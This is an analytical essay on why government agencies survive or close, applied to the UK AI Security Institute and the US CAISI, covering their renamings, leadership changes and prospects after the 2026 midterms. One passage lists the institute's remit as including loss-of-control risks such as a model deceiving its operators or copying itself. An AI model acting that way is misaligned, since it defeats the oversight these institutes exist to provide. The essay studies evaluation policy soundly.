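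Whether an office counts as surviving can depend on how survival is defined. In 1949 the National Archives moved into the General Services Administration with a new name and extra duties. Lewis treats the result as a new agency, but Boin and colleagues count a single continuous body because it kept its leader, building and staff.

For a young office, Lewis's sample is the better guide because it includes agencies that died early. His definition of death works less well for judging durability, because an agency can count as dead while most of its staff continue the same work. Glor (2013) screened 33 studies of organisational mortality, kept 21, and found that average death rates were highest in the American federal government, above those of private firms. That makes Lewis's high figure more believable, although Glor's federal average may be partly based on Lewis's data.

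### How risk changes with age

Carpenter and Lewis proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises and then falls. An older theory held that the risk is highest just after an agency is created and falls each year as it gathers allies. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, a politician can't directly observe whether an agency is competent or loyal, and learns mainly from rare failures such as a scandal. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so the politician waits until there have been enough failures to justify it. The risk starts low because a new agency hasn't had time to fail that often. It rises as bad agencies accumulate failures, then falls because the agencies that remain are mostly those that seldom fail.

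To test the idea, they fitted a hazard curve that can take either shape:

h(t) = (λ/σ)(λt)^(1/σ − 1) ÷ (1 + (λt)^(1/σ))

Here λ sets the timescale and σ sets the shape. The hazard rises and then falls if σ is below 1, but falls from the start if σ is above 1. Their estimate of σ was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which supports a rise followed by a fall.

The timing of the peak is much less certain. The peak falls at around year five in the unadjusted data, at year two or five in a model with a separate estimate for each year, and between years five and twelve in the smooth curves. The article's abstract gives five years, but its conclusion gives twelve as the better estimate.

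The evidence that the risk of ending rises in the first few years is also weaker than the article suggests. In the year-by-year model, the odds of ending in year five were about double those in year one, but the difference is barely significant at the 10 per cent level. Early endings were still common among the 63 New Deal bodies, of which 19 lasted five years or less and 54 per cent ended within twelve.

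### What law, design and party explain

In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. Ending a statutory agency usually required Congress to act, and statutory agencies had more opportunity to win supporters on its committees. The estimate probably exaggerates the effect of the law itself, because a legislature is more likely to pass an act for an agency it already supports.

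The New Deal figures are less clear. Bodies created by law lasted 37 years on average and the rest 23, but Boin and colleagues found no significant effect once they accounted for other differences. Having a board or commission in charge seemed to raise the risk of termination for the first six and a half years and lower it afterwards. Independence from other agencies seemed to follow a similar pattern, with the change coming after five and a half years.

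Those turning points deserve little weight, because the fullest model estimates 20 separate effects from just 47 recorded endings. Boin and colleagues call their conclusions robust because they have 1,854 annual records on the 63 bodies, but most of those records only show that a body lasted another year.

Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. He found the largest increase, 236 per cent, when control of the whole government had passed from one party to the other. A change of majority in the House of Representatives made little difference by itself.

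Party turnover explains much less about why New Deal bodies ended. Democrats had created all the bodies that ended, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 per cent of them. Some were relief agencies, which were no longer needed when unemployment fell.

### British evidence

Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, studied 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008. These are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers, such as regulators and grant-giving councils. A change of governing party had no effect on their risk of ending, although it might be expected to matter more in Britain, where a majority government faces no separately elected president who could save an agency. Regulators set up to reassure investors lasted longer than other bodies, as did those with more substantial legal forms.

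James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015) reached a different conclusion about executive agencies, which deliver services under closer ministerial control. Using data from 1989 to 2012, they found that politics affected an agency's survival more than its performance did, and that ministers asserted themselves by ending agencies their predecessors had created. The two results are compatible because Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies. A new minister may have less reason to close bodies that governments deliberately place beyond ministers' control.

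Public finances affect agency survival differently in the United States and Britain. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, which they attribute to the immediate cost of shutting one down. Greasley and Hanretty found that British agencies were more likely to be closed under heavily indebted governments, especially left-wing ones. OTA, which was closed to save money, fits the British pattern better than the American one.

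The closest British match for a foresight office is probably an advisory body, and these have fared badly. O'Leary (2015) studied the coalition government's October 2010 plan to cut the number of public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger. A body's age also affected its chance of being listed, but political turnover did not. Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'* cites an Institute for Government count in which the number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 roughly twelve years later, an average net loss of more than a tenth each year.

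### Applying the findings to AI safety institutes

AISI and CAISI are both about three years old. Of the fifteen foresight bodies, thirteen lasted beyond three years, and ten of those thirteen reached ten years. That suggests a body of the institutes' age has a 77 per cent chance of reaching ten years, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 to 92 per cent.

The American research gives some reason to expect worse for CAISI. It has no statutory basis, and the current president is from a different party than the president who founded it. In Lewis's model these two disadvantages multiply, so CAISI's hazard of termination would be more than three times that of an otherwise similar agency with a statute and a president from its founder's party. This comparison doesn't forecast how long CAISI will last, and it doesn't account for how much support an AI institute might attract.

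Surviving for three years is not very reassuring either, if Carpenter and Lewis are right that the risk peaks later. Their explanation, which rests on rare and visible failures, applies readily to a testing institute, where such a failure might be a dangerous capability that evaluators missed. Their timetable is less likely to apply, because CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations since its founding, which may give politicians grounds to judge it sooner than they would judge an ordinary agency.

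The British results are harder to apply because AISI sits inside a government department and is neither a regulator nor an arm's-length advisory council. It is closer to an executive agency, so James and colleagues' findings about new ministers are more relevant than the lack of a party effect among arm's-length bodies.

Lewis excluded advisory and research bodies, as well as offices too small to appear in the government's own manual, so a small centre inside NIST might never have entered his data. None of these studies follows agencies beyond 2012. Lewis's definition also gives odd results for the institutes. It counts CAISI as surviving because CAISI never left NIST, despite two name changes. AISI has changed both its name and its parent body, so a researcher who decided that its functions had also changed would record it as terminated, even though its directors still write to the prime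 minister.

The studies mainly count formal endings. Carpenter and Lewis considered including agencies that budget cuts had left existing only on paper, but decided against it, partly because they thought such cases were rare and often preceded formal closure. An AI institute could end up this way without any budget cut, if its evaluators left for industry or developers stopped providing models. That decline would not appear in a list of abolished agencies, but it would show up in yearly figures for staff, spending and tests completed before models are released.

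## Changing the name to keep the office

The British and American institutes have both outlasted several names, and renaming can be a survival strategy. An office, or a minister who wants to keep it, gives up a name that opponents dislike in the hope that they will leave the rest alone. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. A new government wants a visible break with its predecessor.
2. A new name supplies that break more cheaply than closing the office.
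3. Once it has the break, the government has no further reason to end the work.
4. So the work can continue under the new name.

### Foresight offices that outlived their names

Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, set up the Forward Studies Unit in 1989 to report directly to him. In 1999 it published five scenarios for Europe in 2010. Romano Prodi turned it into the Group of Policy Advisers, José Manuel Barroso into the Bureau of European Policy Advisers, Jean-Claude Juncker into the European Political Strategy Centre, and Ursula von der Leyen into a service called IDEA. Each version kept a small staff with access to the president, but the unit lost its long-term focus because presidents also wanted its advice on current policy. Since 2020 the Commission has published annual foresight reports, but its Secretariat-General and research centre do much of the work on them.

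Canada's Policy Research Initiative began in 1996, when senior civil servants wanted to rebuild long-range research after budget cuts. It ran studies with several departments at once and published a journal, *Horizons*. In 2011 it became Policy Horizons Canada, which does horizon scanning and writes scenarios. It still served the whole government, but lost most of its broader research programme and its early place in the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department. Foresight gained from the renaming, at the expense of other research.

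France's planning commissariat kept its name for more than a decade after national planning ended. Jean Monnet founded it in 1946 to write multi-year national plans. The last plan ended in 1992, and the government abandoned the next one in 1993. The commissariat became the Centre for Strategic Analysis in 2006 and France Stratégie in 2013. President Macron created a separate High Commission for Planning in 2020, and in 2025 the government merged the two into the High Commission for Strategy and Planning. National plans have not returned, even though "planning" is back in the title. Through all these changes, the prime minister kept a staff of analysts who study long-term questions.

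### Britain: from safety to security

The British institute's first name changes took place under a single government. The Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes its purpose as the same throughout, which is true only of the safety work. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the taskforce's two other jobs, finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed in the department.

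Ministers set out the new institute's remit in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It would evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. The first evaluations would probably cover four areas:

- misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy
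- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, for instance if a model deceived its operators or copied itself

Fifteen months later, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change from Safety to Security in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". They would continue to study weapons, cyberattacks and how AI could undermine human control. He added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

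Kyle presented all this as continuity. In a statement to both houses, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he wrote that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He was right about security, which the founding paper had explicitly put in scope, but wrong about bias. The UK government's 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed risks to explore, ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The AI Safety Institute also reported hiring Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as research director for societal impacts.

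Kyle said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a competition to fund technical solutions and its work on AI assurance. Burnham abolished that department seventeen months later, so anyone relying on Kyle's statement now has to find out which ministry took over the work.

AISI continued other research on societal impacts. In December 2025, for example, *Science* published a large experiment by AISI researchers and academics on how chatbots change people's political opinions. The 2023 list had included persuasion under both misuse and societal impacts.

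### How critics and defenders read the British change

Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would stop working on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" to focus on cybersecurity and crime. This overstates the change, because Kyle told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was more precise. He welcomed quick action on criminal misuse but objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias, and he also wanted attention to jobs and the environment. The founding paper had not listed jobs or the environment among the institute's first evaluations, so the renaming changed little on those two subjects.

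Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, worried instead that superficial checks carried out in the name of security could give advanced models approval for use in defence before they were ready. She welcomed signs that AISI might examine the dangers of such use, such as security flaws in the models and leaks of sensitive training data. She also wanted evaluation kept apart from industry partnerships. The UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities, which gives this concern some basis.

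The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, defended the change, telling DIGIT, a technology news site, that its focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle went further in Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, saying that the institute's work "won't change", though the same announcement gave it a new team. The defenders have the better case for anyone mainly worried about weapons or loss of control, but the critics do for anyone worried about discrimination, because a government body had planned to test for it and a minister then ruled it out.

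### The United States: from safety to standards

In May 2024, the American institute's aims were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support institutions and cooperation in the field, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. This meant testing advanced models, writing guidelines, doing technical research, and working with civil society as well as companies.

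In June 2025 Raimondo's successor replaced these goals with six tasks, listed in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Model testing, guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers and coordination with other agencies continued. But CAISI would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the examples, although the wording leaves room for it. CAISI was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and to check the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence.

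The largest change was in the purpose of the international work. Raimondo had wanted the institute to build a network of foreign counterparts and develop safety science with them. Lutnick wanted CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help the United States dominate AI standards.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the main role as "more or less the same". In MacKenzie's press release, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation also called the change a continuation of the core mission and credited support from both parties. The group had been campaigning for government AI testing, so it had good reason to emphasize continuity, but it was right that the testing work continued.

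NIST said its 2026 testing agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had "renegotiated" to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan.

### The order on "super intelligence"

CAISI's third name comes from President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which covers the whole executive branch rather than CAISI in particular. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, the order aims to improve public perceptions of AI at a time when 71 per cent of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

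Agencies must use "super intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, but they don't have to alter existing regulations, contracts or grants. For now the order uses federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, so a simple program that makes predictions from data can qualify as super intelligence. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal analysis, the effects will probably be mostly administrative unless Congress adopts a different definition.

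Other agencies followed the same instruction. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended it to speeches, emails and job titles but left legal language unchanged. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November and promised to continue its programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

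CAISI's six tasks are the same as in June 2025, except that they use the new terminology and refer to the vaguer "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST may have made the second change before the order.

| Renaming | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | Bias and discrimination | Weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards, loss of control | Criminal misuse team; closer work with defence scientists |
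| US, June 2025 | Building international cooperation on AI safety | Model testing, guidelines, voluntary agreements | Assessing adversaries' systems; opposing foreign regulation |
| US, autumn 2026 | No task | All six tasks | No task |

### The international network

The institutes' international network also replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name, most likely because the British and American offices that lead it had both dropped "safety" from their own names. The old name had also been inaccurate from the beginning, since Raimondo's plan included the European AI Office and other government science bodies that were not safety institutes. "Measurement" describes work that all the members can do together, even when their governments disagree about regulation.

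### Whether the argument holds

New governments often want to break with their predecessors. Each European Commission president from Prodi onwards renamed the advisory service, and Lutnick attacked the previous administration when he renamed CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Other cases fit less well. In Britain, Labour had been in office for only seven months, but Kyle claimed continuity with the institute's past. Canada's Conservatives had governed for five years before the 2011 renaming, and Trump's second renaming of CAISI replaced a name that his own administration had chosen.

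Renaming an office is easier than creating a new department, but it has drawbacks for an office that writes standards. Mondaq's analysis notes that federal terminology may now diverge from international standards and state laws, which still refer to AI. CAISI has to write guidance for companies in terms that much of its audience doesn't use.

Changing the name can also help only when a minister dislikes what an office stands for, not when the minister wants its budget or resents its findings. A renamed OTA, for example, would have cost Congress just as much.

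The weakest step is the assumption that a government will leave an office's work alone once it has renamed the office. A minister who is changing the name can easily change the tasks too, and both Kyle and Lutnick did. Nobody can know whether Lutnick would have closed the institute if it had insisted on keeping "safety" in its title. The large studies of agency survival don't help much either. Lewis's results, for example, do not show whether renamed agencies last longer than others.

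### Telling protection from replacement

Renaming an office protects its function if the same specialists keep doing the same work, but replaces that function if the budget goes to a different job. The same renaming can protect some work and replace the rest. In Britain, work on loss of control continued, while work on bias gave way to other priorities.

The first thing to check after a name change is how many of the people who ran the tests before it still run them, ideally a year later, when those who stayed only to finish a project have had time to leave. Senior appointments are a poorer guide. Hogarth chaired the British body both before and after it became the Security Institute, but that doesn't show whether its evaluators stayed.

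The work programme takes longer to judge. Signs of continuity include new results that build on old tests, software the office still maintains, and agreements under which developers still provide models before release. New terms in those agreements matter as much as their survival, because an institute could keep its access but lose permission to test for certain risks. NIST has not explained what changed when it renegotiated CAISI's agreements.

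Dropped topics are the hardest to notice because offices seldom announce that they have stopped studying something. Kyle's speech was unusually explicit. Without such a statement, an observer can list the subjects in an office's last plan under the old name and look for new work on each. This check would have shown that French planning ended in 1993, thirteen years before the office was renamed.

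CAISI's publications, however, probably overstate how far it has turned towards the tasks Lutnick added. It recently published assessments of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, both Chinese models, but it can test an unreleased American model without publishing the result.

A break in the work need not coincide with a new name either. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), CAISI has lost staff and stopped publishing its research, and Congress was already asking in August why its safety reports had stopped. That was at least a month before the order on super intelligence. The centre did still help issue the guidance on AI agents in October. Someone who dated the change by the new name would place it in the autumn and attribute it to the wrong event.

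## Party identity and changes of government

Partisan coding is the perception, accurate or not, that an office belongs to one party or leader, so that opponents gain by closing or remaking it. This perception can have several sources, and giving the office a new name removes only one of them.

The most obvious source of an office's party identity is its founder's party, since a new president may assume that an office his predecessor created serves his predecessor's aims. The office's vocabulary is another source. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name, he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the same statement. Staff can also bring a political association from a former employer, whether that was a politician or a company with political enemies. Most findings also help one side of an argument. OTA's reports on missile defence helped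 the Democrats who wanted to cut the programme, whatever the staff intended.

These sources need different remedies. A minister can change an office's vocabulary in a day but cannot change who founded it. An institute can hire fewer people from controversial companies, but it would lose some of the best candidates. It can do least about its findings, because it would fail as an evaluator if it avoided results that one party dislikes.

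### CAISI from Biden to Trump

The Commerce Department set up the American institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not undo the institute's creation (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

The US AI Safety Institute still lost its leaders in early 2025. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, which housed the institute, stepped down at the start of the year. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February after a year in which she negotiated the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Insurance Journal (2025) reported at the time that the administration's plans for the institute were unclear.

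Two weeks later, the institute seemed unlikely to survive. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 February that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and described the institute as "gutted". Federal probation typically covers an employee's first year. Meyer put the planned cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, and noted that most of the institute's staff were still on probation. Both articles described planned rather than completed dismissals, and the institute survived.

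The institute was in danger in February more because it was new than because of its association with a party. The administration was dismissing recent hires across the government, and the same cuts threatened NIST's semiconductor programme. But an office founded by the last president is likely to be staffed mostly by recent hires, so such cuts fall heavily on a predecessor's projects even if nobody intends them to.

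Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, and in June 2025 he kept the institute under a new name. NIST now says he "re-established" it as CAISI, wording that gives the Trump administration partial credit for founding it. In its AI Action Plan, the administration then directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and unflattering findings on that subject would not embarrass either American party.

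By January 2026 CAISI had defenders in the president's party. At a hearing, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, announced a bill to make CAISI permanent, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said he supported the idea. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios wanted the centre to concentrate on standards, so his support may not have extended to testing.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI kept evaluating models, although many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. Elon Musk's xAI was among the companies that signed a testing agreement in May 2026. Musk's companies had stayed out when OpenAI, Google, Meta and others agreed to help the institute write guidelines under Biden. xAI's decision to sign suggests that the centre's association with Biden had faded, though by then the company also had commercial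 reasons to want its models tested.

### The removal of Collin Burns

The worst disruption to CAISI's leadership came fifteen months after the change of president. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 23 April 2026 that the Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI and had then replaced him with Chris Fall.

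Reports differ on whether he had started, but they are compatible, because a new federal employee can spend the first days in the job on onboarding. Mitchell, who writes for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, described him as still "in the onboarding process". Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, and ABC News reported that he was hired and fired within days.

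The reason is less certain. The only reason a Commerce official gave was that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to Hansen's summary, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company.

That antipathy had been building for months. Anthropic had irritated Trump's allies in the technology industry by presenting itself as more careful about safety than its competitors. In autumn 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "fearmongering", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic then told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic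 a "supply chain risk to national security". Majumdar and Camino Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Trump bans AI firm Anthropic from federal agencies* that Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to phase out Anthropic's products.

The Anthropic explanation is likely but has some gaps. Burns's LinkedIn profile listed his job there, so the White House could easily have known about it before he was chosen. Relations between the government and Anthropic were also improving that month. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using one of the company's models. But the government was still fighting Anthropic in court, and officials who were content to use its software may not have wanted one of its former researchers to run the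 government's tests.

A conflict of interest would have been a more neutral objection, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but the Commerce Department did not mention one in its public statement. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, has led CAISI's safety work under both presidents, so a past job at an AI company did not by itself disqualify someone.

Burns was a technical researcher, and the reports of his removal mention no work for a party. His partisan label came from his employer, Anthropic, which had acquired it partly from other employees. Fox News listed Anthropic staff who had worked for Democrats, including a communications employee from the 2020 Biden campaign. A few days before Burns's removal, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) linked Biden's technology advisers to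 a non-profit funded by one of Anthropic's major investors. Burns had no part in any of this, but a White House official looking for reasons to distrust him would have found many in these connections.

### Chris Fall and the acting director

Fall had no such label. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned after about three months. Mitchell (2026) broke the news in *SCOOP* on 20 July 2026, and the Commerce Department confirmed it the same day.

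A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In its April statement, the department had called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit, so it may have come up with this explanation later. Officials gave CyberScoop no further details.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, later wrote in a letter to Lutnick that public reporting showed the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men (Khanna, 2026). The first reports support that description of Burns's departure but not of Fall's.

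During Fall's tenure, CAISI made a finding that helped a company the administration was fighting. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of CAISI's view, and no published evidence connects the finding with Fall's resignation a few weeks later.

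Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as head of NIST only on 30 June, and now had both jobs. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that it had not done so.

### AISI under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded AISI in 2023. Labour won the July 2024 general election, and Keir Starmer's ministers kept the institute but renamed it the following February. Starmer resigned in the summer of 2026. Andy Burnham, also from Labour, succeeded him on 20 July, the day Fall's resignation became public in Washington.

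Burnham dismissed the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and other senior ministers who had served under Starmer, but he kept Kanishka Narayan, AI minister since September 2025. He also raised the post's rank so that its holder attends Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

AISI has therefore been through only one change of party. Burnham had reasons to distance himself from Starmer, but little to gain from treating the institute as a Conservative project, since Labour had already run it for two years.

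Sunak created both the institute and its former parent department in 2023. Starmer kept both, but Burnham abolished only the department. The founder's party was the same for both, so it can't explain why only the department closed.

### Why AISI survived

Survival over so short a period needs little explanation. At the 3.8 per cent annual hazard estimated from the fifteen foresight bodies, an office has this chance of lasting the two and a half years since Labour took power:

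(1 − 0.038)^2.5 = 0.91

If AISI had faced three times that hazard, its chance would still have been

(1 − 0.114)^2.5 = 0.74

AISI was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to survive if it was an ordinary office as if it was a badly endangered one, so any explanation for its survival needs other evidence.

Politicians tend to prefer cross-party agreement as the explanation. It fits the British case, but the main evidence that the parties agreed is that Labour kept the institute, which is what the agreement is supposed to explain. The American evidence is better because it doesn't depend on CAISI's survival. Obernolte based his bill on recommendations from a bipartisan House task force and drafted it with a Democrat, Lori Trahan. In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials after press reports that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its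 test results. Budd (2026) called its experts a trusted resource for American AI companies and asked the administration to let them keep working and, where possible, publishing.

Khanna, who belongs to the other party, made a similar request seven weeks later. Both men relied heavily on CAISI's work on Chinese models. Budd praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek, and Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing on propaganda in Chinese models. They might stop agreeing if CAISI published a damaging finding about an American company with allies in one party.

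CAISI also had much more trouble than AISI despite this support. Members of Congress from both parties can help keep an office open, but they can't prevent the White House from removing its director.

Civil-service continuity explains more of the difference between the two countries. British officials normally stay when ministers leave, and Ian Hogarth has chaired the institute under all three prime ministers. In Washington, the heads of both NIST and the institute had left within three weeks of Trump's inauguration. CAISI still had some continuity below that level, since Christiano stayed and testing went on. Keeping the specialists lets an office's work continue under a new government but doesn't stop that government from closing the office. The coalition closed the Strategy Unit in 2010, even though civil servants worked there too.

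A low public profile could protect an office, because opponents gain little from attacking something voters have never heard of. This is a poor explanation for AISI's survival. Sunak launched the institute around an international summit he hosted, which made it the kind of personal project that often ends when its patron leaves office. AI had also become a prominent subject in British politics by the time Burnham took office. Obscurity may have helped the American institute in early 2025, when the new administration had no evident plan for it. But obscurity also leaves an office with few defenders. OTA had this problem when newly elected members who hardly knew it voted on its budget.

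Labour ministers kept the institute for seven months before renaming it, so the national-security framing came too late to explain their first decision to keep it. However, the founding remit covered weapons and cyberattacks, so ministers could already see a security purpose in the institute. The framing could have mattered more to Burnham. The interim director of the institute he inherited, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Burnham has not said publicly whether this influenced him.

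### Whether a security framing removes partisan coding

A security framing does not reliably remove partisan associations that come from an official's former employer. Lutnick had given CAISI a security mandate ten months before Burns's appointment, and Burns was removed anyway. The argument for the framing is that both parties want to stop terrorists from making weapons and foreign states from breaking into power grids, so an office that works on those dangers belongs to neither party.

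In this case it may even have made that partisan association worse. A former employer matters more when an office handles security secrets and a cabinet member has formally called that employer a security risk. Hegseth's designation covered Anthropic as a supplier, not people who had left the company, but it gave officials who distrusted Burns a reason that sounded less political than party loyalty.

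The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic was only partly partisan. It began over what the Pentagon could do with the company's models, and a Democratic administration might also have objected to a supplier's conditions. But an issue can become partisan through its association with a leader as well as a party, and by April Trump had personally ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. In June, after the export controls, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between the company and the administration.

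The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the security framing may have removed the partisan associations that came from CAISI's founder and its old vocabulary, even if it did not remove those that came from its staff. The administration replaced Burns, but twelve days after the first report of his removal it also announced new testing agreements with three companies, which gave the centre more work. If officials had still seen CAISI itself as a Democratic office, Burns's appointment would have given them a good excuse to shrink it.

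However, officials worried about hacking might have expanded the testing regardless of the centre's mandate. Anthropic's Mythos model had just shown how good AI was becoming at hacking, and Axios described the new agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation.

An institute that frames its work as security also competes with agencies that have a stronger claim to the subject. Budd noted in his letter that Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency the job of developing a classified process for assessing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Budd did not list CAISI among those agencies.

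AISI has not faced a comparable test. No British government has been in open conflict with a leading AI developer, and Starmer's government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute. British ministers have so far had no political reason to care which AI developer an evaluator came from.

### The American midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. By 12 November they had at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Republicans keep their majorities until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

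The most immediate change will be that Democrats run the committees. Khanna could only ask Lutnick to explain Burns's removal and the halt in publication, but a Democratic committee chair can hold public hearings on both and subpoena documents. Democrats will also lead the committees that write spending bills, so they can propose more money for CAISI and attach conditions to it.

The Democrats can't appoint its director, and they will need Republican votes to change the law. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, five more than the Democrats had by 12 November. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 35 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved unanimously, will expire on 3 January with the outgoing Congress's other unfinished bills unless it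 becomes law first.

Lewis's research gives some reason to think the result will make closure less likely, since he found that the risk to an agency roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Divided government may protect CAISI less than it protected most agencies in his data. No statute requires the centre to exist, so the Commerce Department could close it without asking Congress, although Democratic committees could make that politically damaging.

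Democratic support could also make it harder for Republicans to defend CAISI. Until January, a Republican who defends it is asking his own party's administration to make better use of one of its offices. Budd wrote his letter in that spirit, and praised the administration's work on cybersecurity. After January, a Republican who does the same may seem to be joining a Democratic investigation of the president. If the hearings focus on why Burns lost his job, Republicans will be under pressure to defend Trump, and some may come to see CAISI as the Democrats' cause.

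Democrats could reduce that risk by starting with subjects on which Republicans have already supported the centre, such as Chinese models. But this would delay scrutiny of the removal of a director, which disrupted CAISI more than any vote in Congress did.

The centre could also come to be associated with Republicans. It now has Trump's preferred term in its name and reports informally to his White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials might alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. If Democrats win the presidency in 2028, the new president may see the centre as Trump's office, even though a Democrat founded it, and replace it with a new agency. Obernolte warned against this when he announced his bill, saying it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration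 spin up a brand-new agency".

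## Where in government the institute sits

A president who wanted to replace CAISI in 2029 could cite its links with Trump's White House as well as its name. Those links illustrate a trade-off people often describe in deciding where to put small expert offices. An office next to the head of government hears about decisions early and can persuade busier departments to cooperate, but it may lose its purpose when that leader goes. An office inside a technical agency or a line department (a ministry with its own services or industries to look after) attracts less attention and has a larger organisation around it, but its findings must pass through several layers of people with other priorities.

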